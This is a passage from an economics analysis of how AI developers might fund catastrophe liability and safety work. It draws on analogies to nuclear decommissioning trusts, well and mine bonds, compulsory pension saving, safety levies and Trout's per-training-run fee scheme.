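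The reserve has to be new money to change the developer's incentives. If shareholders put in another $30 billion, the developer would have $60 billion to lose. If courts were sure to hold the developer liable, the safety work would then be worth $300 million a year to it, just enough to cover the work's cost. Borrowing the $30 billion would not have the same effect, because the owners could still lose only their original stake and the lenders would lose the rest. The lenders would have to judge the danger, much like investors in catastrophe bonds.

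New money is expensive because investors in an AI company expect a high return, while a trust should hold safe assets that earn little. If the gap is 5 percentage points, a $30 billion reserve costs $1.5 billion a year. That gap looks reasonable, since the blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's junior debt trades at a yield of around 8.5 percent. If the trust earned 4 percent, the gap would be 4.5 points for debt, and usually larger for equity because shareholders tend to want a higher return than lenders.

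If insurers offered the same $30 billion of cover, it would cost $1.8 billion to $3 billion a year, at 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. The premium covers expected claims, whereas a developer with a reserve pays for accidents with its own money, at an average cost of $300 million a year (1 percent of $30 billion). Including those losses raises the annual cost of the reserve from $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion, the same as the cheapest insurance.

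Separate reserves also tie up more money than a shared fund. Five developers holding $30 billion each would have to lock up $150 billion, at a cost of $7.5 billion a year. A shared fund of $60 billion would cost $3 billion a year and, if the developers' accidents were independent, could pay $30 billion for each accident in all but about one year in 100,000.

Either way, the reserve is expensive for what it achieves. The safety work averts $500 million of expected harm a year and costs $300 million, a net gain of $200 million. Paying $1.5 billion a year for that gain makes sense only if the reserve also prompts other precautions or society puts a high value on compensating victims.

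### Nuclear decommissioning trusts

American nuclear plants show that companies can set aside very large sums for decades. When a reactor closes for good, its owner has to decommission it, which means removing the radioactive material and cleaning the site. Since 1988, the federal regulator has required owners to arrange the money for this in advance.

Under the NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, a nuclear plant's owner can pay the full cost of decommissioning before the plant opens or build up a fund during its life. The money must be in an account outside the owner's control. Only owners that recover the cost through regulated electricity rates, or through a charge their customers can't avoid, may rely entirely on a fund that grows over time. Others have to pay upfront or add a guarantee. AI developers have no captive customers, so by this logic they would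 have to do the same.

The minimum sum depends on the type and power of the reactor. For the largest reactors of the commonest American design, it is $105 million in January 1986 dollars, multiplied each year by

0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B

where L, E and B measure how far the costs of labour, energy and waste burial have risen. If labour costs had tripled, energy costs had doubled and burial costs had risen tenfold, the multiplier would be 4.41 and the minimum $463 million. Burial would account for half of the multiplier, although its weight in the formula is only 22 percent.

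In its latest review, the regulator found that all 94 operating reactors met its funding requirements. Their trusts held about $84 billion at the end of 2024, according to *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding* (Kock, 2026). But the formula behind those requirements doesn't give the actual cost of decommissioning a plant. Kock writes that it assures "the bulk of the funds". That seems generous, since the investment consultancy Callan (2025) found that site-specific estimates totalled more than $65 billion, compared with $33 billion under the formula.

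Callan calculates that the trusts held 82.5 percent of their owners' cost estimates in 2022, which implies a gap of about $17 billion, and almost 100 percent in 2024. Trusts owned by public utilities were still only 76 percent funded. Owners did little to close the gap, paying in only $163 million in 2024. Most of the improvement came from the stock market, where the S&P 500 rose 58 percent in two years. The typical trust of an investor-owned utility has 64 percent of its money in shares, so it would lose about a fifth of its value if share prices fell by a third.

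The legal protection of the money has worked better than the estimates of how much is needed. State regulators used to supervise most of the trusts through their control of electricity prices. When states deregulated their power markets, the federal regulator issued a rule in the Federal Register (2002) that set terms for the trusts of owners no longer under price control. It also required every owner to give notice before taking money out of a trust early. Some owners objected that nobody had found any improper payments. A few small ones have been found since. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC could improve decommissioning trust fund oversight, OIG reports* (2025) describes four violations in 2023 and 2024, in which owners spent a total of $266,000 on unrelated work, out of about $100 billion held in the trusts.

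The NRC also bars many trustees from buying shares or bonds issued by the plant's owner or by any other reactor owner. A trust for AI accidents would need a stricter version of this rule, since a catastrophe would probably also lower the value of the technology shares that make up much of an ordinary index fund.

### Why a disaster is harder to fund than a clean-up

A reactor's owner knows that the plant will close, roughly when, and what similar plants have cost to dismantle, so it can save a little each year. An AI developer that saved $1.5 billion a year would have $30 billion after 20 years, before investment earnings, but an accident is as likely in the first year, when the fund would hold only $1.5 billion, as in any other.

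A full reserve from the first day solves this problem, but it will probably not be needed. If the chance of an accident is 1 percent a year, there is an 82 percent chance of none in 20 years. By then the developer would have paid $30 billion in extra capital costs to keep $30 billion available. A reactor's reserve, by contrast, will almost certainly be spent on clean-up.

The required sum is also harder to defend. If an owner thinks the formula for its reactor is wrong, engineers can examine the plant and produce a better estimate, but nobody can examine an AI model and determine whether its worst accident would cost $10 billion or $1 trillion. Lawmakers would have to choose a number, and developers would have reason to lobby for a low one.

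### Clean-up bonds for oil wells and mines

The required amount of a bond can stay low for a long time, as it did for oil and gas wells on federal land. A company that drills there must provide a bond to pay for plugging the well and restoring the site if the company fails to do so. For more than half a century, the minimum was $10,000 for all of a company's wells on one lease, $25,000 for all its wells in a state, or $150,000 for all its wells on federal land nationwide.

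In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the government held $204 million in bonds for about 96,000 wells, or $2,122 per well. Cleaning up a well cost from about $20,000 to $145,000. Even at $20,000 per well, the bonds would have been about $1.7 billion short of the full cost. Taxpayers would not have owed the whole shortfall, because most operators clean up their own wells, but a failing operator had little reason to spend $20,000 to recover a $2,000 bond. In 2024 the government raised the minimum bonds to $150,000 per lease and $500,000 per state and abolished the nationwide bond.

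The cost of plugging a well was known, so the shortfall resulted from fixed sums that nobody updated. Large enough bonds can improve conduct. The economist Judson Boomhower found that after Texas required bonds from all its oil and gas operators, many operators with poor environmental records left the business and pollution fell sharply.

US federal law allows states to accept a "self-bond" from a coal mining company, which is a promise to pay for clean-up backed by a test of the company's finances rather than by money or an outside guarantor. Three of the largest American producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of self-bonds outstanding. They largely replaced these with other guarantees as they reorganised, so the public escaped most of the loss. But the financial tests had failed to show in time that the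 companies were in trouble, and an AI developer could look even healthier just before an accident.

A surety bond avoids this weakness because someone else has promised the money. Under the nuclear rules, a surety that wants to withdraw must give at least 90 days' notice. If the reactor's owner then fails to find an acceptable replacement within 30 days, the surety must pay the full amount into the trust before the bond expires. Under the same terms, a surety alarmed by a new AI model could not leave victims without protection, as an insurer can by declining to renew.

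Those terms would also make sureties reluctant to offer the bond. A surety normally expects to lose very little, because it picks sound companies and can recover from them what it pays out. It could recover nothing from the $30 billion developer after a $100 billion accident. A $30 billion bond would therefore be as risky for the surety as a $30 billion insurance policy, and it would charge accordingly or refuse.

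### Would $20 billion or $80 billion in cash change anyone's conduct?

Trout said that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion or $80 billion in cash. The formula from the running example gives a more mixed result if shareholders add the cash to the developer's existing $30 billion.

| Extra cash required | Total the developer could lose | Value of the safety work if liability is certain | Value if courts hold it liable half the time |
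|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 billion | $150 million a year | $75 million a year |
| $20 billion | $50 billion | $250 million a year | $125 million a year |
| $80 billion | $110 billion | $500 million a year | $250 million a year |

The safety work costs $300 million a year, and $20 billion would not be enough to make the developer do it. $80 billion would be enough, but only if the developer expected to lose in court. Anyone who thinks the developer would still not do the work at $80 billion has to believe either that courts will often let developers off or that developers' leaders don't decide by comparing the cost of the work with the expected loss.

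Trout thinks many of these leaders sincerely believe that whoever wins the race to build human-level AI will decide humanity's future, and someone who believes this will not slow down to protect $80 billion. OpenAI's investors valued it at $300 billion when he wrote, so its owners already had far more than $20 billion to lose from a ruinous accident, and the cash would have added little to their fear of one.

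The answer to Trout's question depends partly on where the cash comes from. If OpenAI had been required to set aside $20 billion it meant to spend, nearly four times its 2024 research and development budget, it would have trained fewer models or trained them later. This would have reduced the scale of the risk even if nobody at the company became more careful. The question leaves out this effect, which may be the most important one for a start-up. Mistral probably could not have met the requirement at all.

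Anthropic has since acquired more cash than Trout imagined. On June 30, 2026 it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. It was due to receive about $79.4 billion more from selling shares to the public in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its improved finances strengthened its resolve to do the right thing and that it would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). thezvi, however, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would not slow its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry did too. If that is right, competition constrains Anthropic more than a lack of money does, as Trout would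 expect.

But this is a poor test of the thought experiment, because Anthropic is free to spend the money. It has agreed to pay more than $475 billion for computing power over the next seven to ten years, and can't cancel most of the contracts. That is $48 billion to $68 billion a year, so without revenue its June holdings would have lasted two or three years. A rule that locked up $80 billion would have left it with about $52 billion, and it might then have had to raise more money or buy fewer chips.

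### How OpenAI and Anthropic plan to pay claims

Both companies have considered paying large claims themselves. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed setting aside money from investors and creating a captive insurer. Dey (2025), who summarised the article for Reuters, notes that another person familiar with OpenAI's policy put its cover for new AI risks much lower than the reported $300 million. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible claims. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, which could not confirm the article.

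Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own funds towards settlements, but according to EconoFact it is unclear how much of the $1.5 billion copyright settlement the company will pay directly. The full settlement is about 1 percent of what Anthropic held in June 2026.

These plans concern lawsuits over harm that people say has already happened. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) mentions copyright suits by authors and The New York Times, and a suit by the family of a teenager who died by suicide. Setting money aside for such claims is sensible financial planning, but moving shareholders' money into a captive or a special account gives a developer no new reason to prevent a catastrophe. It could even leave the victims of a later accident worse off if the company had reserved the money for other claimants.

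### A reserve that shrinks as a developer becomes safer

A fixed reserve costs a developer the same whether or not it makes its models safer. Bank regulators instead adjust capital requirements to the riskiness of a bank's loans. If a bank must have $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary business loans, it might need only $4 for every $100 of safer mortgages. An AI regulator could likewise let a developer release part of its reserve once someone had verified that its models were safer.

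A smaller reserve, partly released once the developer has done the safety work, could give the developer the same incentive at a much lower cost. If the law required $10 billion of new money and released $4 billion after the work, the release would save the developer $200 million a year in capital costs. The lower risk of losing its own money would save it another $220 million if courts were certain to hold it liable, or $110 million if they did so half the time. The total savings would be $420 million or $310 million, both more than the $300 million cost of the work. The reserve itself would cost $500 million a year before the work and $300 million after it, compared with $1.5 billion for a fixed reserve of $30 billion. But victims would have less money to claim.

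The saving in capital costs does not depend on court decisions, so an adjustable reserve, unlike insurance, could influence a developer that expects to win most lawsuits. It could also influence Alphabet, which could already pay for the $100 billion accident, because locking up cash costs even a rich company money.

A reserve set as a share of revenue would be simpler but would miss most of this benefit. Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, according to thezvi. Even a 35 percent requirement would come to only about $12 billion, and it would fall if customers left rather than if the models became safer.

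The arrangement depends heavily on who decides whether the developer has earned the release. Unlike an insurer, a regulator or a licensed verifier would lose none of its own money by making a mistake. The developer in the example would gain $200 million a year from a favourable verdict, so it could afford to spend heavily on persuading the decision-maker. Lenient credit ratings did similar damage before 2008, because the rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities.

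Combining the reserve with a small insurance policy would give an insurer a financial stake in the judgment of how safe a developer is. The developer might buy $2 billion of catastrophe cover from an outside insurer, and the regulator could reduce the required reserve when the insurer lowered its price. The Hindustan Times reports that insurers already sell small policies to AI companies, partly to reassure regulators and investors. The regulator would have to make sure that the price had fallen because of the developer's safety and not because insurers were competing for its business. The regulator would also learn more from a $2 billion policy about how likely an accident was than about how large it might become.

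Outsiders can check containment much better than alignment, so a regulator could reasonably release part of a reserve to a developer that isolates its dangerous tests, protects its model weights from theft and can shut down a runaway agent. The regulator should hold the part that covers misalignment until someone can confidently rule misalignment out. Until then, research on the problem would not entitle the developer to a release.

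## Compulsory pension saving as a model for safety spending

Insurance and reserves change what an accident would cost a developer, but the developer still decides how much safety work to do. A law could instead require developers to spend money on safety, as many countries require workers to save for old age.

### Why states make people save

There are three common arguments for compulsory saving. People give too little weight to the distant future. Some save nothing because they expect relatives or taxpayers to support them in old age. Others mean to save but keep putting it off, because what they decide today does not bind them next year.

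Economists use a single formula, present bias, to describe both the undervaluing and the procrastination. Collins, in *Present bias*, writes the value today of a series of payoffs as

U₀ = u(x₀) + β[δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + … + δᵀu(x_T)]

where u(x₁) is the value of what a person receives one period from now, and so on. The ordinary discount for each period of delay is δ, and β is an extra discount on everything that does not happen now. Both lie between 0 and 1. If β is below 1, as Harris and Laibson, in *Instantaneous Gratification*, explain, the person discounts steeply over the short run and gently over the long run.

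Suppose the developer in the running example could pay for the whole $100 billion accident and courts were sure to hold it liable. The safety work costs $300 million this year and averts $500 million of expected losses in later years. If β is 0.5 and δ is 1, the developer counts those losses as $250 million and declines the work, even under full liability. But if it considers today whether to do the work next year, it halves the cost too, compares $150 million with $250 million, and decides to go ahead. When next year comes, the cost is immediate again and the developer declines. It could postpone the work forever while sincerely planning to do it.

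Insurance might not solve this. If the insurer cut the premium only at the next renewal, the developer would count that saving at half its value too.

A company can also undervalue the future consistently. If it halved the value of everything for each year of delay, it would compare next year's cost of $150 million with a benefit worth $125 million and reject the plan in advance. Only the present-biased company would want someone to hold it to its plan. Laibson shows in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* that present-biased consumers have a motive to limit their later choices, for example by holding an asset that takes time to sell.

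Valdés-Prieto's *Justifying Mandatory Savings for old age* reviews five arguments for compulsion, including shortsightedness, and finds only one convincing. This is the argument that workers misjudge how long and how expensive their old age will be, and discover the mistake too late to correct it cheaply. An overconfident AI developer could similarly misjudge danger, even if it cared a great deal about the future.

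### How much compulsory saving is new saving

A worker who has to put $1,000 into a pension can put $1,000 less into the bank. Compulsion then changes where the money is but not how much the worker saves. A developer could respond to a safety mandate in the same way, by cutting safety work it would otherwise have done.

The best-known measurement comes from Denmark. In *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowd-Out in Retirement Savings Accounts*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2012) used tax records covering the whole population's wealth to follow people who moved to an employer that paid more into their pension. Many of these people were also making voluntary contributions and could have offset the increase by reducing them, but more than 40 percent of these contributors left their own payments unchanged.

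Total saving, including ordinary bank and investment accounts, rose by about 90 cents for each extra dollar the employer contributed. Part of that rise came from higher total pay. After allowing for this, Chetty and colleagues estimated that moving a dollar from wages into a pension would add 83 cents to total saving. The results were similar for workers who had lost their previous jobs in mass layoffs, which suggests that the effect was not simply due to people choosing generous employers when they wanted to save more. The effect did not appear to fade over ten years.

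Denmark also ran a compulsory scheme from 1998 to 2003 that put 1 percent of earnings into a separate retirement account. In its first year the scheme exempted people who earned less than 34,500 kroner, about $6,000, so the researchers could compare people just above and just below that line. Among people who already paid into pensions, the compulsory contribution raised their pension saving by about 95 percent of its amount. The estimates for total saving were much noisier, but they did not show that people saved less elsewhere. From both sets of results, the researchers concluded that at most 15 percent of people actively offset such contributions.

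Subsidies raised saving far less. When Denmark cut a tax break on one type of pension account in 1999, about 83 percent of affected contributors did not change their payments. Most of the others stopped contributing to that account and saved the money elsewhere. The researchers estimated that a dollar of subsidy raised total saving by 1 cent, although the margin of error allowed for up to 23 cents.

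Later evidence is less encouraging. Choukhmane and Palmer (2025) point out in *The Effect of Increasing Retirement Saving on Consumption, Balance Sheets, and Welfare* that the Danish scheme took only about $50 a year from people near the earnings line. They studied a larger change in Britain, which raised the minimum contribution for workers in workplace pensions from 2 to 8 percent of pay in 2018 and 2019. For every pound of lost take-home pay, people cut their spending by only 34 pence. The rest came from lower bank balances and more credit card debt. People with little money in the bank mostly cut their spending, while people with plenty drew on their savings.

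Compulsory saving can increase people's net wealth even when they borrow more in response. Andersen, Hansen and Kuchler (2022), in *Mandatory pension savings and long-run debt accumulation*, found that each extra dollar of pension wealth led low-paid Danes to borrow another 42 cents. But more of them also became homeowners, and their net wealth rose significantly.

Pension schemes that people can leave tend to lose much of their effect over time. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found that automatic enrolment raised contributions after one year, but the average gain was modest after three. Choi, Laibson and colleagues, in *Smaller than We Thought?*, estimated that the long-run gain in nine American company plans was only 0.6 percent of income, because workers change jobs and often withdraw the money when they leave.

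Australia has run a much larger compulsory scheme since 1992. Employers must pay a share of each worker's wages into a retirement fund, and that share has risen from 3 to 12 percent. According to Monash University's *Retirement Income Review*, households reduce their voluntary saving by 43 cents for each compulsory dollar, which leaves 57 cents of new saving. An earlier analysis for the country's central bank, *The Effect of the Australian Superannuation Guarantee on Household Saving Behaviour* (2007), found no offset on its broadest measure of wealth, but the estimate was very imprecise.

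The table applies these rates to a law that requires the developer to spend an extra $300 million a year on safety. It assumes that the harm averted is proportional to the new spending.

| If the developer behaved like | Share of the $300 million that is new | New safety spending | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish workers who changed jobs | 83 percent | $249 million a year | $415 million a year |
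| Australian households | 57 percent | $171 million a year | $285 million a year |
| British bank customers | 34 percent | $102 million a year | $170 million a year |
| A company that relabelled existing work | None | None | None |

Offsetting reduces the law's real cost as well as its benefit, so the law would still be worth having even at the British rate, though it would achieve only about a third of what its sponsors promised.

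A frontier developer probably resembles the active minority more than the typical Danish worker, because it employs people to notice new costs and reduce them. The Danish study has some evidence for this. Most employers changed their pension contributions after the 1999 tax reform, while most workers did nothing. The richest developers also resemble the British savers with money in the bank, who could meet the new requirement without giving anything up.

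However, a company can offset a mandate only by cutting safety work it already does. A developer that does almost none would have to do more, unless it could relabel other spending. Similarly, Choukhmane and Palmer found that minimum contributions worked fairly well in Britain because they affected people who saved too little and had little effect on those who already saved more than the minimum. A minimum safety budget would likewise have the most effect on the developers that now spend least.

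### Whether developers undervalue the future

Companies do not have the impulses that lead a person to spend a pay cheque, but the people who run them have biases. Trout reviews research suggesting that people often treat a very small probability as zero, and that managers share this and related biases. Older companies in industries that have already had a catastrophe tend to manage such risks better, which is a reason to expect the problem to be worse in frontier AI. However, most of the studies concern consumers, and none of this evidence gives a value of β for OpenAI or Google.

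A company can also act as if it were present-biased when nobody in it is. Suppose the developer's leaders weigh the future correctly but think there is an even chance that rivals will put them out of business before the accident could happen. They too would count the $500 million as $250 million and decline the work. A chief executive who saw an even chance of leaving before then, and who cared only about losses while in charge, would do the same.

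A mandate could make all these companies do the work, but they would respond differently. The present-biased developer would welcome a law that took effect next year. The developer that fears its rivals would see the law as a loss of $50 million a year and look for a way round it, unless the law also slowed its rivals enough to improve its own chances.

In July 2026 more than 1,000 people at frontier AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Their request resembles a saver's request for a locked account, except that a saver can lock up money alone, whereas a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind. The letter is therefore better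 evidence of a race than of present bias, and it gives more support to a rule that binds every developer than to one designed to correct each company's judgment.

### Expecting a rescue

Some people save too little because they know the state won't let them starve. The equivalent for companies is the expectation of a bailout, which Trout calls "charity hazard". A government cannot credibly promise not to rescue a critical industry or help disaster victims. If it doesn't charge for that protection in advance, companies have less reason to be careful. Trout's example is the banks that were too big to fail in 2008.

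Even a fairly small chance of rescue could change a developer's decision. Suppose the developer could pay the full $100 billion and was certain to be liable, but its leaders thought there was a 40 percent chance that the government would pay the bill and leave the shareholders unharmed. The safety work would then be worth $300 million a year to the developer instead of $500 million. Since the work costs $300 million a year, any greater chance of rescue would lead them to decline it.

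Governments have tried to charge for such protection, with mixed success. The American flood insurance programme has struggled to set prices that reflect risk. The federal terrorism programme, which shares large losses with private insurers, charges essentially flat rates and collects them only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that it has made insurers less careful than similar programmes in other rich countries have. But the promise of public help with losses above a certain level persuaded companies to buy more private insurance than they otherwise would have.

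It is hard to know whether AI developers expect a rescue. The argument for compulsion is also weaker for AI safety than for pensions. A government that refused to support a pensioner with no savings would leave that person destitute, but after an AI accident it could compensate the victims and keep important services running while letting the developer's shareholders lose everything. If the law set this out in advance, developers would have much less reason to count on public money. A safety budget would make an accident less likely but, unlike insurance or a reserve, would not provide money to pay for the damage if one happened.

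### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, the main input to AI research besides staff. Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people, after both its leaders resigned.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never got close to 20 percent. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Tech Brew cites a later report in The New Yorker that the team received only 1 or 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In a 2024 letter, it described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety generally, which would allow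 it to count work by other teams.

The pledge failed much as the present-bias formula predicts. OpenAI made the promise when most of the cost lay in the future, then reviewed its computing budget every quarter. Each quarter the chips had an immediate use in a product, while the benefit of the research was still years away. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it would get 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the last year. A company that meant to keep the promise could therefore postpone nearly all of the spending until the last year without breaking it.

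The evidence doesn't prove that bias was the cause. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another source said the team had struggled from the start. The loss of an internal ally, a change of mind about the research or fear of competitors could also have caused the shortage.

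Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the pledge would have weakened over time, because it promised 20 percent of the computing power the company had in 2023 rather than of what it would have later. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 1.25 percent of the 2027 total. A binding version would need to define the share each year, specify which work counts, and let someone outside the company check compliance. OpenAI could also have transferred the computing time to an independent body at the start, which would have worked like Laibson's slow-to-sell asset.

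### A compulsory safety budget

The best-known target for safety spending is higher than OpenAI's pledge. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They argued that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety, and that many of the problems had received little attention and would not be solved by building larger models. They did not derive the one-third figure from an estimate of what the last dollar would achieve, or propose a law to enforce it.

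A legal minimum of one third of research spending would require a developer to spend $1 on safety for every $2 it spent on other research, raising the cost of making models more capable by half. This could slow development even if the safety work achieved nothing, and it would affect the developers with the largest research programmes most. A third of OpenAI's research and development budget for 2024 would have been roughly $1.7 billion.

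Workers who are forced to save for a pension want the fund to invest well, because they will live on the proceeds. A developer that is forced to spend $300 million on safety loses little if the money achieves nothing, since outsiders would bear most of the harm. It might even prefer safety projects that also improve its products. Pension law can therefore deal mostly with the size of the contribution, while a safety mandate would also have to control how well the money is spent.

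*How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 paper by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would require developers to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research or donate it to outside safety groups. They would have to publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. Publication is meant to discourage developers from using this computing power to make their models more capable, since a developer that did so would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would then not have to decide whether each project was really about safety.

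The rule is clever, but it could make the research less useful. As the AI Futures Project admits, a developer might keep its best models and methods out of experiments it had to publish, although those most need testing. The group would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold details, but auditors would then have to make some of the judgments that publication was meant to avoid.

The group would start the minimum at about 5 percent, low enough to do little damage if developers spent all of it on making models more capable. If the rule worked, the minimum would rise to about 25 percent. Developers would also have to use 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving only 5 percent for other research. The group assumes that safety research would still advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of computing power on that other research would.

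Starting low has a drawback, because safety research is harder to postpone than saving. A worker who saves nothing at 30 can save more at 50 and still retire with something, but safety research finished after a catastrophe cannot prevent it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this for a developer whose AI systems increasingly automate research over 18 months. In the model, knowledge gained early reduces the danger in every later month, so the developer should do more safety research relative to customer service at the beginning than at the end.

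In Gan's main scenario, the developer initially devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, 50 percent to making models more capable and 45 percent to serving customers. With no change, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, reduces it to 51 percent, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the initial risk is 25 percent instead, it falls to 14 percent. These starting risks are assumptions, so the results show the value of acting early rather than the actual danger.

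The model also shows that a law setting only a minimum for safety would leave the developer an important choice between taking the computing power from its customers and taking it from its other research. Cutting other research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but customers then wait longer for better models. In Gan's baseline, taking the computing power from customers causes the smaller loss if they would receive more than 63.5 percent of it once the 18 months were over. But Gan notes that at least 73 percent of one developer's computing costs in 2026 went on things other than serving paying customers. With so much going to research, the loss would be smaller if the computing power for extra safety work came from there.

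Gan finds that setting aside a fixed share for safety does almost as well as choosing the share with full knowledge of how safety research works, as long as that research doesn't also speed up capabilities. This favours a simple rule over waiting for better information, but the condition is doubtful because much safety research also makes models more useful, as work on human feedback did.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would instead wait for evidence of danger. The government would set thresholds for automated AI research, and developers would have incentives to move resources into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing models only after crossing one. This avoids burdening developers whose work turns out to be harmless, but research that takes several years would start only after the danger had arrived. A small permanent minimum for safety spending, with a larger one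 above the threshold, would keep researchers and methods ready.

### Paying developers to do it voluntarily

A tax credit would avoid compulsion. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* describes a 25 percent credit, proposed by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, for research into AI security and responsible development. If the credit came straight off the developer's tax bill, the $300 million of safety work would cost it $225 million. The present-biased developer with full liability values that work at $250 million, so it would then do the work.

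In Haykel's own example, however, a company with $40 million of qualifying research can exempt $10 million of its income from tax. At the American federal corporate rate of 21 percent, this is worth $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of what the company spent. On the same terms, the safety work would still cost the developer about $284 million, so the developer would decline to do it.

To avoid paying for work that companies already do, the proposal requires a developer to publish its findings and to spend more on qualifying work than it did the previous year. The second condition would be hard to meet for long, since a developer that raised its budget to $300 million and kept it there would lose the credit in the second year. The qualifying subjects also include data privacy, fairness and research on how people work with AI, so a developer could meet the condition by expanding work that its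 customers already want and adding nothing to long-horizon safety.

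## Levies on developers that pay for safety research

A government could also charge developers a levy and pay other people to do the research. The levy can discourage risk if safer developers pay less, and it can fund research that no single developer would pay for because rivals would share the benefit. These two purposes need different charges, and few of the AI taxes that lawmakers have proposed would serve either.

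### Flat and risk-priced levies

If each developer had to pay $10 million a year into a research fund, the $30 billion developer in the running example would owe the same amount whether or not it did its own safety work. If courts were sure to hold it liable, that work would still be worth $150 million a year to it, half of what the work costs. A charge on revenue or computing power would give the developer a reason to stay smaller, but it wouldn't reward the safety work either.

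A risk-priced levy could instead charge the developer for the harm it would leave unpaid. That harm is $70 billion of the $100 billion accident, so at a 1 percent annual chance the levy would be $700 million a year, or $350 million with the safety work.

| Levy | Yearly charge without the safety work | Yearly charge with it | Yearly value of the work to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | $150 million |
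| Flat | $10 million | $10 million | $150 million |
| Risk-priced | $700 million | $350 million | $500 million |

Unlike insurance, the risk-priced levy could also make up for the fact that courts often do not hold developers liable. If courts held this developer liable half the time, it would expect to pay only $150 million of the $1 billion in yearly harm, and the levy could charge it the other $850 million. Halving the risk would save it $425 million in levy and $75 million in damages, again a total of $500 million.

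A flat levy reduces risk through the research it funds. The research project described earlier costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points at each of five developers. A developer with $30 billion would save $30 million a year in expected losses, which is less than the project costs, so none would fund it alone. If all five pay $10 million a year, the fund can cover the project, and each developer gains $20 million a year after paying the levy. Outsiders gain another $350 million a year.

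### A fee for each training run

Trout designed a scheme that would serve both purposes. The government would promise to pay for AI disasters that insurers won't cover, and developers would pay a compulsory fee for that promise.

1. Each year, a government agency estimates how much harm various disasters would do. It then asks independent experts, and the developers themselves, how likely those disasters are.
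2. The agency uses the answers to set a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.
3. A developer pays the fee for every training run above a certain size. It may not start one unless it took part in the latest survey.
4. Developers give money to safety research projects of their choice, and the government uses fee revenue to add to their gifts.

Trout measures size in "effective compute", the number of operations in the training run multiplied by a factor for how efficient training methods have become.

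The American government once set indemnity fees for nuclear plants by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed number. Trout points out that this gave owners no incentive to reduce risk except by limiting the plant's power. His own scheme could have the same fault. In his sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a certain disaster is for an AI model trained with a certain amount of computing power. If all the questions were like that, two developers who used the same amount of computing power would pay the same fee, even if one guarded its model much better. The safety work in the running example would lower the developer's fee only if it convinced the experts that every model trained with that much computing power had become safer, and then rivals with such models would save just as much.

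To reward the developer that did the work, the survey would have to ask about each company separately, and the experts would need to know what goes on inside each one. Experts who had seen only Anthropic's public risk report, for example, might have rated its monitoring more highly than METR did and set its fee too low.

### Paying experts for honest answers

The usual way to reward forecasters is to wait and see who was right. That doesn't work for a disaster that may never happen, or that would leave nobody to collect the reward. Trout therefore uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004 and that pays people before anyone knows the truth. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer it. An answer then earns the score

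log(x / y)

where x is the share of experts who gave that answer and y is the share that the experts, on a geometric average, predicted would give it. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group expected.

Suppose 100 experts each say whether the yearly chance of a disaster is above 1 percent and predict how the group will answer. Thirty say yes and 70 say no, but the average prediction was 20 and 80. A yes scores log(30/20), or 0.41, and a no scores log(70/80), or −0.13. At $10,000 a point, each expert who said yes gains about $4,100 and each who said no loses about $1,300. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, so nobody gains by falsely predicting that their own answer will be rare.

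Experts do best by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect more yes answers than colleagues who believe it is low will. That expert therefore thinks the group's average prediction of yes answers is too low, and that yes is the answer most likely to be more common than predicted. An expert who believes the risk is low has the same kind of reason to say no. But this reasoning works only for someone who expects most of the others to answer honestly too.

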